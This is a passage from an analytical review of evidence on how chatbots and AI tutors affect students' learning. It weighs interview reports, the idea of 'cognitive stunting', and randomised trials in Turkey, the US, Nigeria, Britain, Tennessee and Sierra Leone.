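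This is one of the better observations in the interviews because a teacher can check it by asking a student to explain a sentence in the essay. However, teachers are most likely to ask students they already suspect. Students also forgot what was in their homework before ChatGPT, and nobody in the study compared how much they remember of AI-written essays with how much they remember of essays they wrote themselves.

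Dependence, the fifth risk on the Brookings list, is partly about confidence. AVID Open Access describes students who come to feel that their own work won't be good enough without AI. These students may still be able to write a sound paragraph but no longer trust it. They need proof that they can manage alone, rather than the teaching required by a student who never learned to write paragraphs.

AVID Open Access also describes a "flywheel effect", in which AI gets better, so people trust it more and use it more, first for schoolwork and eventually for entertainment, relationships and decisions about their lives. Unlike Maya's loop, this one is driven by improvements in the product, so it could continue even if a student's abilities never weakened. The student would then lose autonomy, because someone who asks a chatbot which subjects to take or whether to end a friendship gets out of the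 habit of deciding.

One teacher told the researchers, "We are completely addicted," but the rest of the remark is about getting easy answers. People may seek those simply because they are easy, whereas addiction in the literal sense means they cannot stop even though they want to or are being harmed.

### The calculator comparison

People had similar worries about earlier tools. Columbia University suspended Roy Lee after he built an AI tool for cheating in job interviews. He now runs a start-up called Cluely, whose manifesto admits that the product is cheating, then adds "so was the calculator. So was spell-check. So was Google." Education Futures similarly argues that critics once feared the effects of writing, print, calculators and search engines, and that learners adapted each time by changing what they learned and how.

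Burns and colleagues accept that keyboards and calculators let people offload work, but say that AI "turbocharges" it. Suppose, for example, that 130 pupils are going on a trip in buses that hold 48. A calculator will divide 130 by 48, but the pupil has to work out that the problem calls for division and that an answer of 2.7 means ordering three buses. A chatbot can do all of this from a photograph of the question.

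Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, call offloading beneficial when a tool removes a burden that has little to do with what the student is trying to learn. If a tool checks the grammar in a history essay, for example, the student has more of their limited working memory left for the argument. Offloading is detrimental when the tool does the work that produces the learning, which here is finding and structuring the argument. On this account, the same chatbot can help or harm within a single assignment. Which tasks are beneficial to offload also depends on the lesson, since students in a grammar lesson need to check grammar themselves.

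The second reply to the comparison, from Burns and colleagues, is that professionals mostly use AI to speed up work they already know how to do, while students "are not mini-professionals". A lawyer who has written hundreds of routine letters can spot a bad chatbot draft, but a pupil who has never written one can't, and she may never learn to if the chatbot always writes the first draft. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist, made much the same argument to Fortune, saying that novices who use the tools experts use to offload work learn only to depend on them.

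This reply is persuasive, but age is only a rough guide to whether someone already has the skill, which is what matters. A 40-year-old who starts learning Spanish is a novice too, and a 16-year-old who has mastered long division loses little by using a calculator.

Schools' experience with calculators partly supports both sides. As Conversable Economist (2025) points out, schools still teach arithmetic by hand even though they know pupils will later use calculators. That suggests teaching the skill first and allowing the tool afterwards. This order is harder to enforce with AI because pupils do so much of their essay writing at home, on devices where a chatbot is always available.

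Technology leaders make the more radical objection that learning to write unaided may no longer be worthwhile. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they are baffled by teachers who have returned to handwriting and supervised essays, since writing is already the leading use of AI at work and chatbots write more fluently than most people. Their case is strong if the purpose of a school essay is to produce good prose, but most teachers set essays to make pupils work out what they think, and a better chatbot doesn't help with that. Interviews from 2025 can't show which skills these children will need as adults.

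### Cognitive stunting

In her essay of May 2026, Winthrop concluded that her own report had used the wrong words. She and her co-authors had debated the terms and chose "offloading" and "decline" because participants described their experience that way. She now objects that children cannot offload skills they never acquired, and that "decline" usually refers to the loss of mental function in old age, while children are still building theirs. She also rejects "debt" and "atrophy", and proposes "cognitive stunting", a term she first used publicly at Davos in January.

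Without help, Maya scored 60 in September and 58 in the spring, so she has hardly declined. But her classmates have moved from 60 to 68, and a teacher who compared Maya only with her earlier self would miss that she has fallen behind them.

The comparison is with physical stunting, in which poor nutrition, repeated infection or neglect keeps a child from growing normally. Since 1977, American paediatricians have checked children's height and weight against norms for their age. They treat a low result as a reason to investigate, not as a diagnosis. Winthrop wants similar checks for children's thinking, and suggests that Congress hold hearings or commission studies on whether they are feasible.

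The calculation would be simple. For height, doctors use a score that shows how far a child is from the middle of the age group:

z = (child's result − median for that age) ÷ standard deviation for that age

The World Health Organization counts a young child as stunted if the child's z-score for height is below −2. Suppose 14-year-olds had a median score of 50 on a test of unaided reasoning, with a standard deviation of 10. A child who scored 28 would have a z-score of −2.2 and would merit a closer look.

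The hard part is choosing what to test. Winthrop mentions the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests with age norms for people from 7 to over 85, and asks whether it would detect the effects of fewer "effortful thinking" experiences. It might not, because it measures basic capacities such as memory and attention, and a teenager could do well on those without being able to build an argument. A test of argument, unlike a measurement of height, would depend on what the child had studied and how hard she tried that day.

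Age norms are also difficult to set. If researchers set them by testing children in 2027, when most teenagers use chatbots, and AI had already held many of them back, the lower level would become the norm and the harm would not show up in the results. The World Health Organization avoided this problem with height by measuring children raised in healthy conditions. Researchers could look for children who rarely use AI, but those children may differ in other ways, and a new test would have no scores from 2021 for comparison.

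A low score also wouldn't show that AI was the cause. To establish a link, researchers would need to test the same children repeatedly, record how they used AI and for what, and account for the other influences Winthrop lists, including social media, sleep and exercise. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which follows more than 10,000 young Americans, might provide a starting point. No measure of cognitive stunting exists yet, and Winthrop treats even its definition as an open question.

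"Stunting" is a better word than "decline" for a child who never learned to do something, but it suggests lasting damage, because physical stunting in early childhood is often hard to reverse. A 14-year-old who can't plan an essay may well learn to at 16 if someone makes her practise, and nothing in the interviews shows otherwise.

### What interviewees saw and what they inferred

Interviewees were well placed to observe some steps of the loop and poorly placed to observe others.

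| Step | What the interviews can establish |
|---|---|
| AI makes the task easy | Students experience this directly |
| Marks hold or rise | Students and teachers see the marks, but not what they would have been without AI |
| The student relies on AI more | Students know their own habits, while teachers and parents often have to guess |
| Practice falls | Students know roughly how much they still do alone |
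| Unaided ability weakens or fails to grow | An inference, unless someone tests the student without AI more than once |
| Weaker ability increases reliance | An inference about motive, since convenience could have the same effect |

Students' accounts of the early steps, such as no longer thinking about their homework, deserve a lot of weight because students have little to gain from admitting this and know better than anyone whether it is true. They are much less reliable on whether their minds have weakened as a result.

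In news coverage of the report, Roytburg writes that the loop leads to "a measurable decline in critical thinking skills", but Brookings did not measure anyone's skills. Burns, one of the report's authors, also went beyond its wording when she told Fortune (2026) that she "absolutely" believes thinking, reading, writing and knowledge of basic facts are declining.

Students may be handing their thinking to AI, but some of the decline in reading began before ChatGPT, and teenagers might have complained even then that books were too long. In a 2018 survey of 600,000 15-year-olds in 79 countries, 49% said they read only when they had to, up from 36% about a decade earlier, according to Civil Beat (2025). American high school English teachers assigned an average of four whole books a year in 2008–2009 and 2.81 in 2024–2025, a college teacher reports in an essay for Fortune (2026). Part of that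 fall could have come after ChatGPT, but LA School Report notes that the reading problem is older than the pandemic, and lists smartphones, poor reading instruction and two decades of teaching to tests among the possible causes.

The effects of the pandemic and phones could also combine with those of AI. A pupil who missed a year of writing practice during school closures, can't concentrate for long because of her phone, or has lost motivation has more reason to use a chatbot. AI would then worsen an existing weakness, and taking AI away would not repair the original damage.

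Teachers can partly separate these explanations by comparing homework with work done in class. School closures, distraction and boredom should make both worse. If AI is doing the homework, the homework should improve or hold steady while the same students' supervised work falls behind. Teachers described this pattern when they reported polished essays from students who couldn't explain them. This is good evidence that those students didn't do the work themselves, though a parent or a paid essay writer could produce the same result. It doesn't show how much the students would have learned by doing the work.

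## Experiments: general-purpose chatbots and what students learn

Teachers in the Brookings interviews described students who handed in polished homework they could not explain. A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot causes this by having some students practise with it and others without it, then giving them all an exam in which they can't use it.

A chatbot can raise pupils' scores in practice while lowering their scores in the exam. Suppose two classes each practise ten maths problems. In the class without a chatbot, the average pupil solves three and works out how to do a fourth while struggling with it. She then gets four right in an exam of ten similar problems. In the class with a chatbot, the average pupil hands in eight correct answers, six of them copied, and gets three right in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would think the chatbot had helped a great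 deal.

### A trial in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found a very similar pattern among nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their results in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Its four 90-minute sessions together covered about 15% of the semester's maths.

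In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. The pupils then worked through practice problems, and finally sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Practice and exam both counted towards pupils' grades, and graders from outside the school marked the work.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three arms. This was close to assigning individual pupils at random, because the school had placed pupils in ordinary classes at random. Pupils in the control arm practised with their notes and textbook. Those in the "GPT Base" arm also had a laptop with a chat window much like ChatGPT's, running OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 received a hidden prompt containing the problem and instructions to tutor the pupil and carefully follow the pupil's own instructions.

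The "GPT Tutor" arm used the same model and chat window but much longer instructions, which required GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution. For each problem, the instructions also included the correct answer, pupils' common mistakes and advice on how to respond to each mistake, all written by teachers.

The 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimated effects after adjustment for pupils' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions. Adding those effects to the control arm's averages gives these scores out of 100:

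| Arm | Practice, with any AI help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised students' practice scores by 48% and lowered their exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and the exam scores of students who used it were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's.

The 17% loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, an effect size of about −0.2. It sounds larger as a percentage because the control arm's average was so low. The true loss could plausibly be from about one mark to about ten.

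Pupils who had used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. This supports one part of the feedback loop that Brookings' interviewees described, since a pupil who can't tell that a chatbot is harming her learning has no reason to stop using it. Teachers could also be misled, because both versions narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but Bastani and colleagues found no such narrowing in the exam.

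### Answers and hints

One practice problem asked for the equation of the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A pupil has to find the given line's slope, 2/3, remember that parallel lines have the same slope, write y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), and simplify this to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. GPT Base would typically give the whole solution to a pupil who asked for the answer. GPT Tutor would instead ask what she had done so far. If she had not started, its instructions were to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. She still had to take most of the steps herself, and the exam would test those steps.

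Pupils might also have done badly in the exam because GPT-4 had taught them wrong methods. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time.

Each exam problem had a matching practice problem, so Bastani and colleagues could check whether pupils did worse on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from GPT-4. If so, their scores should have fallen most on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 had reasoned through badly. The researchers found no clear sign of this, although GPT-4's reasoning errors did lower scores on the practice problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered those scores about as much. Pupils knew arithmetic well enough to catch many of these errors if they had read the solutions, so most were apparently copying.

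In the chat logs, pupils with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, and all but a small fraction of their conversations included such a request. Pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, and over the four sessions they increasingly offered their own attempts.

This is good evidence that copying caused the loss, but GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had correct solutions and teachers' notes that GPT Base lacked. No class had a chatbot that gave accurate answers freely, or one that gave hints without the notes, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

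Pupils who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the control group in practice but no better in the exam, so the exam result shows only that the tutor did no harm. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", and the team thinks a more advanced tutor could do better (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*). OpenAI has since added a study mode to ChatGPT that relies on guided practice, and describes a randomised test of it with over 300 college students in *Understanding AI and learning outcomes*.

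Dolan also lists the trial's main limits. It covered one subject in one school when chatbots were new, and it measured only short-term results. The exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the loss lasted or would have grown over a year. The pupils were also fairly privileged. About three-quarters had two parents with college degrees, and 62% had a private tutor, who might have made up for some of what they failed to learn in class.

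### A trial in which ChatGPT helped

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a discussion paper from the economics network IZA, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. They recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. In half the rooms, chosen at random, students could use AI, and every computer had ChatGPT open, running GPT-4o. Students in the other rooms could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website.

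All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without help. They had not known there would be further tests.

The researchers published the paper in July 2026 and revised it in October. Some of the results changed noticeably. The table gives the effect of being allowed to use AI, in standard deviations:

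| Outcome | July version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| Test a week later | +0.27 | +0.21 |
| First essay, AI allowed | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| Second essay, without AI | +0.20 | +0.24 |

In October's figures, students in the control group got 56.3% of the first test right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. A week later, the control group got 50% right and the gain from access was 3.9 points. Only about 70% of the students with access to AI used it, so the effect on those who did was larger, about 0.41 standard deviations on the first test.

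Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so it is the better measure of learning, but its result is less certain. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the later test about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want a figure below 5%.

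The most likely reason these students gained when the Turkish pupils lost is what they asked ChatGPT to do. In the logs, 56% of the students with access had it explain a concept, and 29% had it draft text. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. They also knew little about their topic, so a good explanation was useful to them. The Turkish pupils had just seen their teacher solve similar problems and had a list of answers to fill in.

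Contractor and Reyes tested this explanation by comparing students who used AI to help them understand with students who had it do the work. They call these uses augmentation and automation. The automation users wrote better essays while they had ChatGPT, but that advantage was gone a week later when they didn't have it. The augmentation users stayed ahead of the control group on the tests.

That comparison is much weaker than the main result. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The groups also depend on who sorts them. In July, an AI model read the logs and labelled 32% of users as automation users. In October, a research assistant sorted the users by hand and put 9%, about seven people, in that group.

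The result may not carry over to schoolchildren either. The students were 20 years old on average and had strong admission test scores, and the researchers had told them that their main task was to learn. A 14-year-old may struggle at school and just want to finish her homework. In the July version, the quarter of students with the lowest grades or test scores gained almost nothing.

The researchers also held study time roughly constant, because students had little else to do in the lab. At home, a student can use AI to finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore explicitly decline to conclude that wide adoption of AI would raise learning overall.

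### Your Brain on ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment that has drawn the most attention to AI and thinking. It divided 54 people into three groups to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each participant stayed in the same group for three sessions, and none took an exam. The MIT Media Lab team recorded participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp.

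The main measure was connectivity, meaning how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. It was strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them accurately.

The recall result is the most relevant to schools because it resembles what teachers told Brookings about students who could not remember their own assignments. The brain recordings are easier to misread. People whose brains show less coordinated activity while ChatGPT is writing may just be doing less of the work, and the recordings don't show damage.

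A fourth session, in which eighteen participants returned and swapped conditions, came closer to testing for a lasting effect. Those who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the team interpreted as "under-engagement". Those who switched from writing alone to ChatGPT remembered more of their work, and parts of their brains were about as active as those of the search engine users. This fits the idea that students should learn a skill before they get the tool.

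But if the eighteen split evenly, each group had only nine people, and one or two unusual participants could change the result. The former ChatGPT users had also never written an essay without tools in the study, so there was no earlier recording of their unaided writing to compare with. They may have looked less engaged because the task was new to them, while the people who had worked without tools had done it three times. The former ChatGPT users might have caught up after two more essays.

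Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also urged caution, arguing in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* for a more conservative interpretation of the results. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment.

The study provides very little evidence about children. Kosmyna and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 39, with an average age of about 23, from universities around Boston. These participants had learned to write essays years before ChatGPT existed, whereas Winthrop is concerned about cognitive stunting in children who are still learning. Using ChatGPT could be worse for children than for these adults, but the study didn't test this.

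In her Brookings essay on stunting, Winthrop cites an unnamed study that closely matches this one. She describes "decreased neural engagement" among people who wrote with ChatGPT, a fair account of the recordings. She also writes that their work "was of lower quality" and showed, among other things, "increased vulnerability to manipulation" and "decreased creativity".

Winthrop's account goes further than the evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues write in their summary of the findings that ChatGPT users "underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". They had teachers and an AI judge score the essays, but they do not report in the summary that the ChatGPT essays got lower marks. None of the measures listed there tested whether anyone had become easier to manipulate. The claim about manipulation is better read as a prediction of where reliance on AI could lead. Winthrop also leaves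 out the size of the study and, although her essay is about children, the participants' ages.

### Trials that found little or no difference

Several trials with ordinary chatbots had results between the Turkish loss and the Middlebury gain. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, found no overall change in exam performance among students who studied with AI. According to a summary by Contractor and Reyes, the study had 572 participants at the University of Nottingham, who took a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then practised for about 20 minutes with ChatGPT or ordinary web browsing. Brief written advice on using ChatGPT to learn made no detectable difference. Students who pasted the practice questions into the chatbot attempted more of them and did worse in the exam, but they had chosen to do this, so their lower scores may be due to differences between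 the students as much as to the method.

In two trials in university-level subjects, AI assistance improved students' work but did not change how much they learned. Bassner and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Contractor and Reyes also summarise, gave beginners at the Technical University of Munich a 90-minute programming exercise. ChatGPT improved their work on the exercise but not their scores on a supervised test afterwards.

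*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a longer trial in a course on mathematical proof, in which 75 students got access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On the midterm exam, which students took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Not every trial with younger learners has matched the Turkish result. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions, and gave some of them Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code. By Contractor and Reyes' account, the children with Codex did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations. The two groups did equally well on a test without Codex straight afterwards. A week later, the Codex group may have been somewhat better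 at modifying code, but this result is uncertain because there were so few children. The experiment is a reason not to assume that every child who practises with an AI that can supply answers will learn less.

These trials mostly measure knowledge of what students have just studied, but AI could also affect how willing they are to keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who had used AI help gave up sooner and did worse when working without it. If the drop in persistence holds for children over several years, it could matter more than a few lost marks in one exam, because a pupil who gives up quickly will learn less in every subject.

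### What happens over months and years

Two very large studies followed students for much longer than any of these trials, though neither assigned AI at random.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Pupils began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare how scores changed for those who had started and those who had not. For example, if new users' scores fell from 70 to 60 while the others' rose from 70 to 72, the estimated effect would be −12, because the users' scores would presumably have risen by 2 without AI.

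Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%. Within six months, it lowered scores in monthly closed-book exams by 20%. Scores fell by 18% in the high school entrance exam and 24% in the college entrance exam, and the full drop emerged only after about two years. According to Contractor and Reyes, the losses were concentrated among pupils who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing it for them.

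This is the most alarming result in the field for schoolchildren, and it closely fits the pattern of copying in Turkey. But it depends on the assumption that pupils who started using AI would otherwise have progressed like those who had not yet started. A pupil who is losing interest in school may start using AI for that reason, and her marks would have fallen anyway.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform from the publisher McGraw Hill, which employs four of the five authors. They compared word problems with graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot, and found the 31% fall in high school students' time on word problems that FutureEd reported. Anything that affected all maths equally, such as pandemic school closures, should have affected both kinds of problem.

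Among middle school pupils, time spent on word problems fell by only 9% relative to graph problems, and among fifth graders it did not change detectably. In college placement tests, time spent on word problems fell only when students were unsupervised. If students had become faster at maths, they should have been faster under supervision too.

The researchers then looked at whether college students still knew the material. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously had a 60% chance of getting such a problem right would now have about a 53% chance. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose sharply. School closures or a weaker intake of students could hardly explain why the results moved in opposite directions.

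The estimate of lost knowledge is rough. It comes from about 6,700 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues did not measure which students had used AI. They tested retention only in college students, so the results for high school pupils show that they spent less time on the problems, but not that they learned less.

A trial in Estonia may provide longer-term evidence. The country's national AI Leap programme is testing a learning app with high school students, and Apolitical's *AI Leap* reported that results were due later in 2026. But the app asks students questions rather than giving them answers, so the trial will not show how ordinary ChatGPT affects learning.

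### Whether better models change the result

The Turkish pupils used GPT-4 in 2023 and the Middlebury students used GPT-4o in 2025. Both models are now well out of date. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish practice problems wrong, which would be unusual for a chatbot in late 2026, and the harm might disappear with a more accurate one.

One analysis by Bastani and colleagues accounts for how often GPT-4 erred on each problem, which gives a rough estimate of GPT Base's effect on problems where it made no errors. On those problems, GPT Base raised practice scores by an estimated 36 marks out of 100, about as much as GPT Tutor did. Its overall gain was about 14 marks. On the matching exam problems, the estimated loss was 3.5 marks, compared with 5.4 overall.

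A more accurate chatbot would therefore probably make copied homework look much better. Its effect on the exam is harder to predict. The 3.5-mark loss is an estimate, and the true figure could be anything from a loss of about nine marks to a gain of about two. GPT-4's mistakes may have caused a little of the harm in Turkey, but the trial is too small to show this.

The evidence best fits the explanation that students learn less because copying a chatbot's solution deprives them of practice, whether or not the solution is correct. A pupil who copies a correct solution is also less likely to be caught out by a mistake. The ALEKS records support this explanation, since the time students spent on word problems kept falling through 2025 as models improved, although more students were also taking up AI in those years.

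Better models should help students who want an explanation, because the explanation is more likely to be right and to suit what they already know. The effect on a whole class would then depend on how many students ask for explanations rather than answers. In the experiment in Turkey, where practice counted towards grades and the chatbot would give answers, most pupils asked for them.

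## Experiments: AI built for tutoring

Pupils who used the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial avoided the loss that came with an ordinary chatbot, but they did no better in the exam than pupils who practised with a textbook. Brookings makes the stronger claim that children benefit from narrow use. To support this claim, a trial has to show that pupils who learn with an AI tutor later do better on their own than pupils who spent as much time learning in another way.

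### How an AI tutor responds to a mistake

Suppose a pupil solves 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and gets x = 9 because she multiplied only the x by 3, which gave her 3x − 4 = 2x + 5. If she asks a general-purpose chatbot for the solution, it will normally multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, collect the terms, and give x = 17. She can copy this without noticing her mistake.

An AI tutor works from her wrong answer. It might ask her to put 9 back into the equation, which gives 15 on the left and 23 on the right. If she can see that something is wrong but not what, the tutor could next ask how many 4s there are in three lots of (x − 4). It would show her the corrected first line only if that hint failed, and would leave the rest to her. Once she reaches 17, it could check her understanding by giving her a new equation, such as 5(y − 2) = 3y + 4, without hints.

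Much of this depends on the system developers build around the language model. Google's LearnLM is a version of its Gemini model with extra training for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes its use on the maths platform of Eedi, a British tutoring company. After each wrong answer, Eedi's software sent LearnLM the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. LearnLM's instructions were to write a short question that would help the pupil find the mistake without revealing the answer. A human tutor then approved, edited or replaced the message before the pupil saw it.

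Older "intelligent tutoring systems" also gave hints, but chose them from a stock that experts had written. Two weeks after its report, Brookings published *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (2026), a review by the report's lead author, Mary Burns. Burns writes that the older systems struggle when a pupil asks something their designers did not foresee, while a language model can answer in context and make up a new question from what the pupil has written. Burns also wants feedback on each step of the working. The pupil above could act on a comment about her first line, but not on being told only that 9 is wrong.

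Burns is more sceptical about personalisation. In individualised learning, pupils move through the same prepared material at their own speed. In personalised learning, the goals, content and methods can also vary with a pupil's interests, and the pupil helps to shape the activities. Burns thinks many platforms that claim to personalise learning only individualise it. LearnLM is a fair example, since it responded closely to each error but had no information about a pupil's earlier sessions. One of the human tutors missed being able to greet a pupil she had already helped twice.

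### The trials behind the Brookings view

Burns's review is based on four randomised trials, and she reports "substantial learning gains across all studies". One involved physics students at Harvard, and the other three involved schoolchildren in Nigeria, the United States and Britain.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested an after-school English programme in nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. They worked in pairs on Microsoft Copilot, a free general-purpose chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each session began with a prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor, and a teacher walked around to keep pupils on task but did not teach. Brookings associates products like Copilot with wide-ranging use, but the programme's lesson plan kept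 its use narrow.

The researchers used a lottery to assign places among the pupils who wanted to take part. Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, and 0.21 higher in the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The paper's headline figure of 0.31 comes from a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which pupils were likely to pick up from the sessions.

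De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in English with about a year and a half of ordinary schooling in Nigeria. That implies an ordinary year there adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the gain is less impressive than it sounds. They also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year of sessions, assuming that pupils would keep improving at the same rate for six times as long as the period measured.

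Pupils who lost the draw got no after-school sessions, so the winners had up to 18 extra hours of English. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time alone explains the gain, because extra teaching in groups of about 30 usually achieves little. But they accept that a future trial should include a group with a teacher and no AI. They also cite an after-school programme in India that used adaptive software from before generative AI and raised Hindi scores by 0.23 standard deviations in four and a half months. Some of the benefit in Nigeria may therefore have come from regular practice at the right level, which does not require a chatbot.

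Many pupils also missed the final test (36% of those with a place and 50% of those without). The researchers still found a gain under their most cautious assumptions about the missing scores. The result also depends heavily on one large school, without which the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16.

In the American trial, reported in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested an AI tool they had built at Stanford for human tutors who teach maths by text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button to get three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for others or ignore them. The pupils never saw the AI. Of the 783 tutors in the study, 388 had the tool, by random assignment. They taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6, most of them from poorer families, for about seven weeks in spring 2024.

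Pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. The comparison pupils had the same tutoring without the tool, so extra time cannot explain the difference. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. Tutors with the tool were more likely to ask pupils to explain their reasoning and less likely to offer generic praise, which is a plausible reason for the gain.

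Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by end-of-year maths scores, but this was difficult because pupils kept switching between tutors who had it and tutors who did not. They found no significant gain on the end-of-year test. They estimate that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 standard deviations, which is very little.

The British trial was smaller, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools over seven weeks in 2025. Whenever a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 of them received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. Chance decided whether each chat was with a human tutor alone or with LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. The most useful measure is how often pupils then got the first question on the next topic right, because they had to answer it before getting any help:

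| Help on the previous topic | First question right on the next topic |
|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 66.2% |

The advantage over hints is convincing, although a conversation also takes longer than reading a hint. The advantage over human tutors is uncertain, because the true difference could plausibly range from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's. The LearnLM Team and Eedi also did not test LearnLM alone. The supervisors, all qualified teachers, sent 76% of its messages with at most a trivial change and edited or rewrote the rest, most often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience.

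Burns's word "substantial" fits the Nigerian result better than the other two, though the Nigerian study has the weakest comparison group. Tutor CoPilot had a small effect on short tests, and LearnLM performed about as well as the people supervising it.

### School trials in 2026

The strongest school trial of 2026 produced a much smaller gain. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend that session on Khan Academy's practice exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included other maths software.

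Maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. These figures include pupils who left the sessions after catching up, and the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year is 0.14. Intensive human tutoring typically adds 0.2 to 0.4 in a year, but it costs several thousand dollars per pupil, while Khanmigo costs about $15.

Oreopoulos and Low do not think the AI explains much of the gain, since earlier research on Khan Academy's exercises without Khanmigo found similar benefits per hour of practice. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. However, no group was given the exercises without Khanmigo,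 so it may still have helped the pupils who did message it.

Google had a better result in Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around the AI. In a trial reported in *Teaching with Gemini*, the LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026) randomly chose 24 of 48 maths classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had ordinary maths lessons with teachers who had received the same training. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes, though the true effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49.

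Neither group was meant to get extra teaching, unlike in Nigeria. But some classes logged more than 24 hours with Gemini, the amount of time they would normally spend on maths in eight weeks, so a few may have had additional lessons. The comparison also can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the tablets, pair work and lesson structure that came with it.

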